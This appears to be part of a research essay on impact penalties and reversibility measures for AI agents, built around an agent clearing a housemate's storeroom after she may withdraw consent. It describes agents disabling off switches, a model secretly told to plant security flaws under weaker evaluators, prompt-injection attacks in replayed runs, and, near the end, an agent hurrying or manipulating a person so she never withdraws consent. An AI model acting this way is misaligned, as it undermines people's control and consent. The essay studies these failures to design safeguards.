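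Relative reachability also has a milder version of the old fault. Suppose each of Bea's letters is either whole or shredded, and γ is 1. Each letter the agent shreds halves the number of states it can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for one shredded letter, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The eleventh adds less than 0.0005. If Bea withdraws her consent after ten letters, this penalty gives the agent almost no reason to leave the rest whole.

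The average also counts all states equally, so if the shelf held supermarket leaflets instead of letters, shredding them would still score 0.633. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. For Bea, most of the weight would presumably go to the states in which her letters are whole. But the agent would have to learn that from her, and the score would no longer measure reversibility alone.

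### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units in which the designer expresses the goals.

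Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation with one goal per state. The main difference is that attainable utility preservation also counts improvements. If we use one goal for each of Bea's three states and leave out the division, moving the letters scores 0.067 and shredding them scores 0.667. Both scores are 0.033 higher than under relative reachability because each action also makes one state easier to reach.

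Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If people are about to turn the agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch makes it more capable than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in a gridworld with an off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The result did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the run. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a penalty on all change discourages desirable changes.

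Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, including one with an off switch and one in which the agent could bump into a person. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, without using any information about what people would mind, and as few as five goals were enough to discourage side effects. They argue that breaking something usually makes many goals harder to achieve at once, including goals the designer forgot to specify.

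The version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with doing nothing only one step ahead. In a simplified example, the agent's single auxiliary goal is to stay on, and shutdown is two steps away. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is then 1, although the true difference between staying on and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996. The same comparison could miss the destruction of Bea's letters. If the agent puts them in a sack for tomorrow's shredding van, they are still whole one step later, so the penalty is small. Tomorrow the van will take the sack even if the agent does nothing, so there is no penalty then. Fixing this requires projecting both courses of action further ahead, with a model of what the van will do.

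### Larger worlds, learned scores and calibration

Neither measure scales up easily. Relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, so a thousand times as many states means a million times as many figures. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells, and the experimenters measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. The auxiliary goal was to raise a number that a neural network computed from the agent's view of the game.

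In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. In a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When the experimenters raised λ far enough, it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal can be enough because wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. That may be less true of Bea's letters. A number computed from pictures of the storeroom could change when the shelf empties, but it might barely depend on whether the missing paper was a letter or a leaflet.

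*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) measures irreversibility without a baseline. It trains a function h to give higher values to states that tend to come later. Vases break more often than they mend, so h is higher when more vases are broken, and the rise in h from one state to the next measures how irreversible the change was. These rises add up, so breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. That would suit Bea if she withdrew her consent halfway, because the agent's penalty for sending the fiftieth letter would be about as large as for the first.

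h depends on the behaviour it is trained on. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a workshop for kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Vases there go from broken to whole, so h would rank them the wrong way round. They therefore collect data from an agent that acts at random, which seldom mends anything. But random actions would also seldom put Bea's boxes back in order, even though a housemate could do it in five minutes, so h might exaggerate how irreversible moving them is.

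All these penalties leave the designer to guess how heavily to weigh them. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a version of attainable utility preservation that adjusts the weight as the agent works. Scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller AI models that check for security flaws, replace the Q-values. After each action, the weight changes by

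$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where ℓ_t is the loss from that action, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of loss that the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, the weight rises by 0.285 after a bad outcome and falls by 0.015 after a good one. It therefore holds steady when one action in twenty goes wrong. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α in the long run, provided that the agent always has a harmless fallback and that the evaluators score every other action differently from it.

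The test used 300 programming tasks. In half of them, on average, a strong model had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten calls to a weaker model served as evaluators and scored each solution. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when it ignored the evaluators. The share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, little better than the 12.0% from always taking the most cautious option.

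A guaranteed rate of loss is still a poor substitute for Bea's harm limit. If the guarantee allows one action in twenty to go wrong, that action could be the one that shreds her letters, and the nineteen harmless ones don't make up for it. The weight also rises only after a loss, which is too late for something irreplaceable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is better suited to long-run rates than to extremely rare catastrophes.

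### Five classes of tool call

An agent that works through email accounts and databases has a list of tools but no list of all possible states to average over. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a class from R0 to R4. The last column shows how many tools in their public registry fall into each class.

| Class | What can be restored afterwards | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
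| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Possibly the earlier state, with a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that recalls or makes up for the effect | Act only with explicit authorisation | 115 |

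It is hard for an effect to qualify as R1, because a full record of the earlier state meets only one of the three conditions for restoration. An audit log, for example, may contain such a record, but it doesn't give anyone the right to overwrite the current version.

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. Narrow rules can lower the class for particular uses of a tool, such as a database query that only reads. These rules need care, because a SQL query that begins with SELECT can still call a function that changes data. An operator can also lower a class by having the agent save a copy first, but the original class applies if the save fails. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

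The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. Servers can use the protocol's own labels to mark a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and could compare 481 tools. For 118 of them, the label implied a different class from the registry's, higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. The translation never produces R2, the compensable class, so it missed all 13 compensable tools in the comparison. Ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible were labelled read-only.

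These disagreements do not show which source is right. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, note that the protocol treats its labels as advisory and cite a census of 98,291 tools in which the labels were too coarse to show what a call does. They also trained small language models to ask before destructive calls without showing them which tools were destructive. The models learned the habit but not the reason for it. They tied it to particular tool names and lost much of it when the tools were new.

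The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. The review that matched only 75 of 148 labels was hardly an independent check, because Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the tools. He rated 67 tools higher than the registry did and only six lower. The most worrying disagreement is over R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools in that class and confirmed only one as restorable. If his ratings are more accurate, an agent that followed the registry would often act when it should have asked.

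Reversibility is hard to measure partly because a single tool can have different effects in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of the three. The call to close the tab was the same each time, so no single reversibility class could be right for it.

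To find out how often an agent would have to ask for approval, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, someone had hidden malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace it to a particular action in 29. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, since the request for a page can itself carry data out.

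In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is nine more requests in total than under the simpler rule. Because nobody was there to answer them, the replay cannot show whether people would have refused the harmful actions or approved everything out of habit.

### Searching for a way back

A class records someone's earlier judgement about whether a tool's effects can be undone. Before letting an agent call a tool, the system described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for the steps that would undo that call. It relies on a handwritten list of how a service's tools relate to each other and a record of the current state. A tool with an exact inverse gets a score close to 1. If the inverse works only under some condition, such as a deadline, the score drops to 0 when the condition fails. If another tool can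 compensate for the effect, the score is lower and depends on the loss. Tools that use something up or affect the outside world get 0.

The score of a whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\text{sequence}) = \min_{u}\; \phi(u)$$

Suppose buying back Bea's chair is listed with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%. Selling the chair then scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so the agent may sell it. A plan to sell the chair and shred the letters scores 0, and the system refuses it and gives the shredding as the reason.

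Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger models scored lower than before. For the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to request.

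It is unclear whether the search produced the gains. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, the full system gained 0.080 points, while a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087. The airline's list contained no exact inverses, so the second version refused almost every call that would change anything. Refusing more calls may therefore have helped as much as finding ways to undo them. Kang and colleagues also never carried out the inverse steps to check that they worked.

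In another mode, when POLAR finds no way to undo a call, it searches the user's recent messages for words of agreement and approves the call if it finds any. Kang and colleagues have not validated this search, and they mention negation in other languages as a particular concern. If Bea wrote "yes, shred them" and then "no, leave them", the search might find the "yes" and miss that she had withdrawn it.

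### Whose ability to restore counts

Whether an effect can be undone depends on who tries to undo it, and nearly all these measures are based on the agent's abilities. The reachability formula takes its maximum over the agent's own policies, and attainable utility preservation considers what the agent itself could achieve. Waghmare and Sufi assess what the party making the call has the authority and means to restore. POLAR searches through the agent's tools. The function h reflects how often random behaviour reverses a change, which may differ from what a particular person can do.

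This matters if the agent moves Bea's letters to a cupboard that anyone can lock but only the agent can open. For the agent, the letters are one step from the shelf, so moving them still scores 0.033. Bea can no longer get at them, so for her the reachability of "in place" falls from 1 to 0 and that of "shredded" from 0.9 to 0. With her abilities in the same formula, locking the letters away scores 1.9 ÷ 3, or 0.633, the same as shredding scores for the agent.

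*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can both miss a bystander's loss of influence over what happens. An assistant can steadily reduce that influence while every state remains reachable by someone, so reachability measures don't change. The paper's alternative is empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's choice of actions affects the states that follow.

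Empowerment also misses some losses because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it stays the same if a person loses one option and gains another. An agent that replaced Bea's letters with blank notebooks might leave her with as many choices as before. Applying relative reachability to Bea's own abilities avoids this problem, because gaining the notebooks would not cancel the loss of the letters.

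Sometimes the affected person can restore more than the agent can, as Bea could if her brother had scans of the letters. The agent should therefore also work out what she could restore without its help. If she can restore nothing without it, withdrawing her consent will leave her dependent on the agent she has just told to stop.

### Why disclosure defeats these measures

Suppose the agent photographs one of Bea's letters and posts it in the housemates' group chat. If the agent's model of the world contains only the letters and the chat, deleting the post restores the earlier state in one step. The post then gets the same low score as moving the letters to a drawer, even if all the housemates have read it. Attainable utility preservation also gives the post a low score, because the agent can pursue nearly all of its auxiliary goals equally well whether or not the three housemates know what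 the letter says. Measuring Bea's abilities instead of the agent's does not solve the problem, since she cannot make people forget either.

A designer could define the state to include what each person knows. Every message anyone reads would then be irreversible, including "the shelf is free now". Without weights for what people care about, the measure could not rank the photograph above that message.

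The tool classes handle disclosure with fixed rules. Waghmare and Sufi put content deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. POLAR gives effects on the outside world a score of 0, and Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it. These rules at least make the agent stop and ask, but they put a restaurant booking that passes on Bea's address in the same class as the publication of her letters.

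It is also unclear what counts as disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi do not count notifications that a tool sends as a by-product, so an edit to a shared document can still be classed as restorable even if everyone who follows the document gets an email about it. A reviewer who counted those emails would choose a higher class, which may explain some of the disagreement over Waghmare and Sufi's labels.

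The agent can therefore infer from a high class that Bea won't be able to take a disclosure back, but not how much she would mind. That depends on what the message contains and who will read it, so the agent should tell her both when it asks for her consent.

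## How impact penalties behave after consent is withdrawn

So far, the baseline for Bea's belongings has been the storeroom as she left it. Other baselines become possible once the agent has acted and Bea has changed her mind. The choice of baseline affects whether the agent has reason to put things back, leave them alone or take care before acting.

The penalty applies at every step. If the agent takes action a_t in state s_t, it receives

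$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

where r is the task reward, d is a deviation score such as relative reachability, b is the baseline and β is the penalty's weight. A change that lasts a hundred steps can cost the agent a hundred times or only once, depending on the baseline.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
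- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise baseline, which comes from Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step but everything else it did before that.

Suppose the agent moves Bea's box to the hall on Monday, and on Tuesday a housemate takes his own bicycle out of the storeroom. On Wednesday, the starting-state baseline has the box on its shelf and the bicycle in the room. The inaction baseline has the box on its shelf but no bicycle, because the housemate would have taken it anyway. The stepwise baseline has the box in the hall and no bicycle, because that is the current state if the agent has done nothing new.

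### Interference and offsetting

The starting-state baseline can make an agent interfere with changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 units for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation knocked the sushi off, because they would have been penalized once the customer ate it. Under the other two baselines they left it alone, since the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too. In the storeroom, the starting-state baseline would give the agent a reason to stop a housemate from drinking his own wine.

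The inaction baseline has a different fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 units for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. When the discount factor was 1, they left it off the belt, because removing the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

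The stepwise baseline avoids both faults. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. But this can also remove a good reason to undo something. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty includes the predicted later effects of each action, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

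*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version, in which a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. By the time the car is moving, the agent has already been penalized for the predicted collision, so it receives no further penalty for running the light and would probably be penalized for braking.

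The 2020 paper recommends going back to the inaction baseline. Its agent earns an extra reward for still being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world. The baseline removes tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi for later. Under the paper's formal test for interference, the extra reward gives the agent a motive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, the agent can earn more by departing from its default behaviour than by following it. The method passes this test in any world without chance events, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the sushi gridworld, a version that estimated the extra reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

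To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward. If the agent receives a reward at every step while the vase is safe, it loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that continues to receive rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. The paper concludes that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. The first objection is especially important when someone withdraws consent.

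### What the agent does after Bea withdraws

This calculation applies the published definitions to the storeroom and does not come from any of these papers. It assumes that a box has the same three possible states as the letters, so moving the box scores 0.033 and destroying it scores 0.633. Nothing else in the room changes, so the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same results. The table shows the relative reachability score for three possible situations at the time Bea withdraws consent. In the second, the letters are in a sack that a shredding van will collect at the next step.

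| When Bea withdraws | Starting state or inaction: leave it | Starting state or inaction: put it back | Stepwise: leave it | Stepwise: put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her box is in the hall | 0.033 every step | 0 | 0 | 0.033 once |
| Her letters are in the sack | 0.633 every step | 0 | 0 | 0.033 once |
| Her letters are in shreds | 0.633 every step | Impossible | 0 | Impossible |

The stepwise baseline discourages the agent from returning the box, because having the box in the hall is now treated as normal. The sack is a worse case, since the letters are still whole and Bea withdrew consent in time to save them. The agent gets no penalty if it lets the van take the sack, but a penalty of 0.033 if it takes the letters out. Under attainable utility preservation, which also penalizes improvements, the penalty for rescuing the letters is 0.667, the same as for shredding them. At β = 20,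 the agent loses 13.3 units for doing what Bea asks.

The other two baselines seem to do better, since the agent can stop incurring the penalty by putting the box or the letters back. But it had the same reason to do so before Bea withdrew consent, so that reason has nothing to do with her wishes. If it earns its reward once, for emptying the shelf, it can collect the reward and immediately put everything back, like the agent with the vase.

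Rewarding the agent at every step while the shelf is empty prevents this, but the agent then leaves the box in the hall even after Bea withdraws consent. At β = 20, the penalty for a box in the hall is 0.67 units a step, so a reward of 1 unit a step outweighs it whether or not Bea consents. Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on consent, so no fixed reward can make the agent leave the box in the hall before she withdraws and return it afterwards.

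The literature on offsetting does not fully address this difficulty. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing a step toward the goal, such as opening the door, which is usually good, and undoing the consequences of achieving the goal, which is usually bad. They suggest using a causal model to find those consequences and stop the agent from reversing them. The storeroom agent's goal is an empty shelf, so this rule would stop it from putting the box back even after Bea withdrew her consent. Returning the box has the same physical effect on both days, and only her consent determines whether it spoils the task or respects her decision.

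Bea might also fetch the box herself and take it to her bedroom. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent would then have a motive to carry it back to the storeroom. The inaction baseline doesn't remove this motive, because if the agent had never touched the box, Bea would have had no reason to move it and it would still be on the shelf. The agent therefore counts her response to its own action as a deviation it should correct.

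With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent's penalty for the shredded letters is 12.7 units a step at β = 20, whether it apologises, sits still or tidies the rest of the room. Because the penalty is the same for every option, it doesn't affect which option is best. The agent can reduce the total only by finishing sooner, which doesn't help Bea. With the stepwise baseline, there is no penalty, and the agent has no more reason to help her than if the letters had never existed.

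### A default other than doing nothing

All these penalties treat doing nothing as the safe option. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing causes a crash. It also fails for effects that continue after Bea withdraws consent. If the agent does nothing, the advert for her chair keeps showing her phone number to strangers.

A designer could keep the stepwise comparison but change the default. Once Bea withdraws consent, the agent would compare each action with putting back whatever belongings it can, instead of with doing nothing. Leaving the box in the hall then incurs a penalty of 0.033 at every step, and returning it incurs none. Before she withdraws, the default is still to do nothing, so the agent has no incentive to return the box early.

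In the penalty that Overman and Bayati proposed in 2026, the default action can vary with the situation, and they suggest that it could be the action with the lowest score on some measure of harm. If the designer keeps "do nothing" as the default, however, the penalty can still discourage a better action, because it counts differences from the default in either direction. If an evaluator gives 0.9 to returning the box and 0.2 to doing nothing, the difference of 0.7 counts against returning it, even though the evaluator rates it much higher.

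Vika argues in the comments on the post that a baseline should describe what happens by default, because specifying what ought to happen usually requires people to give instructions for each environment. That is a serious drawback for a general method, which is meant to work without such instructions. But the agent already knows from Bea's withdrawal that her belongings should no longer be where it put them, though it should still ask whether she wants the box on its shelf or in her room. Changing the baseline can't restore the letters once they have been shredded.

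### Three ways to switch the penalty back on

So far the agent has paid for moving Bea's box even while she was happy for it to be moved. A penalty that takes account of consent should be off for the effects she permits and on for everything else. If c_t is 0 while her consent stands and 1 after she withdraws it, the agent's reward for an effect she has permitted becomes

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, c_t\, d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

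The designer still has to decide what the agent should pay for once c_t returns to 1. The agent could pay for everything it has done to Bea's belongings since the start, or only for changes it makes after she withdraws. The designer could also reset the baseline at the moment of withdrawal, so that the agent compares later states with the storeroom as it was then. With doing nothing as the default, the scores are:

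| Rule | Box stays in the hall | Agent returns the box | Letters it shredded earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything since the start | 0.033 every step | 0 | 0.633 every step |
| Pay only for later changes | 0 | 0.033 once | 0 |
| Reset the baseline at withdrawal | 0 | 0.033 every step | 0 |

Resetting the baseline discourages the agent most strongly from returning the box, because the penalty continues for as long as the box is back on its shelf. But it works well for accidents after withdrawal. If the agent knocks over a second box, it incurs a penalty until it picks the box up, whereas an agent penalized only for later changes incurs the penalty once and has no reason to pick the box up.

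Vika describes an inaction baseline that resets whenever the agent earns a reward, which stops the agent from undoing what it was rewarded for. Resetting the baseline when consent is withdrawn uses the same technique, but here it discourages the agent from undoing earlier work that the person now wants undone.

A reset can also help protect the remaining letters if the agent has already shredded some. With ten letters gone, relative reachability gives the agent almost no reason to spare the eleventh. If the designer also recounts the states at withdrawal, counting only those the agent can still reach, shredding the next letter makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 instead of less than 0.0005.

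The three rules differ most in how they affect the agent before consent is withdrawn. Suppose, as before, that there is a 20% chance that Bea eventually withdraws consent, with 10 units for shredding the letters. Suppose also that β is 20 and that the agent is penalized for past changes once, when she withdraws, instead of at every later step. If the penalty applied at every step, its total would depend on how long the agent kept running, so a withdrawal near the end would bring a very small penalty even though Bea had lost just as much.

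If the penalty covers everything since the start, the agent has a 20% chance of losing 12.7 units for the shredding, or about 2.5 units on average. This lowers the expected value of shredding from 10 units to about 7.5. Under the other two rules, the shredding isn't penalized, because the letters will already be in shreds when the penalty comes back on. Its expected value stays at 10 units, and would do so even if Bea were 99% likely to withdraw consent.

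The choice of rule can change what the agent does. Suppose it could instead clear the shelf by carrying the letters to a drawer in Bea's bedroom, which takes extra effort equivalent to 1 unit. If the agent is penalized for everything since the start, the drawer is worth at least 8.9 units, because there is a 20% chance of a later withdrawal, which would subtract at most 0.67 units. The agent chooses the drawer. Under the other two rules, the drawer is worth 9 units and shredding is worth 10, so it shreds the letters.

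Without the drawer, an expected charge of 2.5 units is too small to prevent the shredding, because the score of 0.633 measures lost options, not how much Bea cares about them. β would have to be about 95 for the charge to match her loss of 60 units. The expected charge would then be 12 units, more than the gain of 10, so the agent would not shred the letters at the outset.

### Is it fair to charge for a permitted act?

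Penalizing the agent for everything since the start seems to conflict with the principle that withdrawing consent does not make earlier acts wrong. If the agent shreds the letters on Tuesday with Bea's permission and she withdraws it on Wednesday, the penalty covers something the agent was entitled to do. This would be a defect if the penalty meant that the agent had done wrong. The penalty should therefore stay out of H_Bea, which counts only effects that lacked permission.

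The penalty does make sense, however, as a way to account for risk. A shop that accepts returns sets money aside for refunds, although it does nothing wrong by selling the goods. Similarly, Bea's permission lets the agent shred her letters, but it doesn't make shredding them a good idea when putting them in a drawer would do. The penalty makes the agent consider what she would lose if she changed her mind.

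The penalty on Wednesday can influence the shredding only because the agent expects on Tuesday that it might be penalized. A designer could therefore impose the expected penalty of 2.5 units when the agent shreds the letters, and no penalty if Bea withdraws later. The agent would have the same reason to be careful, but it would never be penalized for a past act because someone had changed their mind. If somebody other than the agent supplied the 20% estimate, imposing the penalty early would also avoid giving the agent a motive to keep Bea from withdrawing.

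The penalty can work against people who know what they want. Bea has an 80% chance of never withdrawing her consent, yet with a high β the agent may refuse to do something that she asked for and would not have regretted. Better information reduces this problem. If she has reread the letters and confirmed her decision, and the chance of withdrawal falls to 2%, the expected penalty is only 1.2 units even at a β of 95, so the agent has little reason to refuse.

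### When other people's gains outweigh Bea's refusal

Once Bea has withdrawn consent, the agent should leave her letters alone however much others would gain from an empty shelf. A penalty summed over people can't guarantee this. When an agent finishes its task, the weighted sum that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose in *Be Considerate* is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]$$

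Here r_1 is the agent's own reward, V_i(s') is the future welfare of person i given the final state, and α_i is the weight the agent gives that person.

Suppose all the weights and the discount factor γ are 1, and the letters are still whole when Bea withdraws. If one housemate would gain 10 units from the shelf and Bea would lose 60, the agent leaves the letters alone. If seven housemates would each gain 10 units, the total gain is 70 and the agent shreds the letters. Doubling Bea's weight only raises the number of housemates needed to thirteen. Under a harm limit, adding housemates makes no difference, because H_Bea doesn't include their gains.

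An experiment in *Be Considerate* illustrates this kind of trade. Two agents need the same key. Returning it lowers the first agent's reward by 1 unit and spares the second a loss of 90, so the first returns it whenever its weight on the second agent's reward is more than 1/90. Such a small weight is enough only because the first agent loses so little by returning the key. If it lost 100 units instead, it would keep the key even at a weight of 1.

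Giving someone a very high weight has its own side effects. In another experiment, one agent loses 20 units whenever anyone walks through its garden. At a weight of 0, the acting agent takes a shortcut through the garden, and at a weight of 1 it walks around it. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 units on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route. If the storeroom agent raised Bea's weight to 10 when she withdrew, it might lock the storeroom to keep her housemates out. A harm limit would only require the agent not to harm her itself.

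A weight cannot replace a waiver either. If the agent set Bea's weight to 0 because she had agreed to the shredding, it would also ignore effects on her bicycle and her chair.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer two other versions that might seem to protect Bea better. One gives the agent no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start, so the housemates' gains no longer count through their welfare. But the agent's own task reward or benefits to Bea herself can still outweigh her loss. As the paper acknowledges, the agent may cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. It could shred her letters and give her a larger shelf, a trade she never agreed to. H_Bea rules this out because it adds up only the harms she has not waived.

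The other version uses only the welfare of the person who ends up worst off. Suppose shredding the letters reduces Bea's welfare from 100 to 40, while a housemate with no storage stays at 30. The lowest welfare is 30 either way, so neither her loss nor her refusal affects the agent's reward.

A weighted sum and a limit can still produce the same behaviour in a particular case. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight of an impact penalty can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an agent maximising a weighted sum makes the same choice as one obeying a constraint. With one housemate who gains 10 units, any weight above 1/6 on Bea's loss of 60 protects her letters. With seven such housemates, the weight must be above 7/6. The right weight therefore depends on how much everyone else would gain from the shelf, and the agent has to recalculate it whenever that changes. The agent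 also has to put everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe as a classic philosophical problem. With a limit, the agent needs to compare Bea's harm only with her own ceiling.

While Bea consents, however, shredding her letters adds nothing to H_Bea, even if she is likely to change her mind, so the limit doesn't account for that risk. A designer who wants the agent to consider it can add a penalty for it to the task reward and keep the limit for after she withdraws. The penalty makes the agent more careful while it may still shred the letters, and the limit prevents it from overriding her refusal in exchange for more reward.

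## What an agent gains by acting before consent is withdrawn

A harm limit that covers Bea's letters only after she withdraws consent gives the agent a reason to shred them before she does. It has her permission this morning and may not have it on Thursday. An agent whose only rule is "have consent when you act" therefore does better by hurrying, as the storeroom figures show:

| When the agent shreds | Chance that Bea has already withdrawn | Average earnings if delay is free | Average earnings if delay costs 1 unit a day |
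|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| After one day | 10% | 9 | 8.1 |
| After two days | 15% | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| After three days | 17.5% | 8.25 | 5.8 |

If Bea withdraws consent in time, the agent leaves the letters alone and earns nothing, so waiting three days earns it an average of 0.825 × 10 = 8.25 units. The loss from delay in the last column is real for the housemate who wants the shelf, but the drop from 10 to 8.25 comes entirely from the cases in which Bea uses her right to change her mind.

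Hurrying is much worse for Bea. If the agent shreds at once, there is a 20% chance that she would later have withdrawn, so her expected loss is 12 units. If it waits three days, the remaining chance is 2.5% and her expected loss is 1.5 units. Neither figure counts towards H_Bea, because the agent has her permission at the commit point.

### Other ways to avoid a withdrawal

Suppose the shredding van cannot come until the third day. The agent can no longer hurry, but the risk of withdrawal reduces its expected gain by 1.75 units, so it benefits from keeping Bea from withdrawing if it loses less than that by doing so. It could praise the empty shelf whenever she mentions the letters, or keep her busy with questions about the chair. It could also, at no loss to itself, fail to mention that she can withdraw. If she thinks her permission was final, she will never send the message.

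The agent also earns more by doing the irreversible work first. If clearing the storeroom takes three days, it earns 10 units from the letters if it starts with them and only 8.25 if it finishes with them. A considerate helper would move the boxes first, because someone can put them back, and leave the letters until last.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that motives like these don't depend on what the agent's goal is. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, the chance that someone will override it lowers how much of almost any goal it can expect to achieve. It therefore gains from making an override less likely, provided that it can do so without giving up more than it gains. Caring about people's welfare doesn't remove the motive, because the agent can reduce the chance of an override without hurting anyone. And if steering Bea away from withdrawing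 does harm her, she is the only one of the four housemates harmed, so an agent that adds up their welfare could still favor it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real systems, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how many agents hold their goals in this settled way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related objection to arguments that agents will resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect people's preferences. That goal would count against rushing Bea. Some current models sometimes continue after being told to stop, although clearer instructions have often prevented this.

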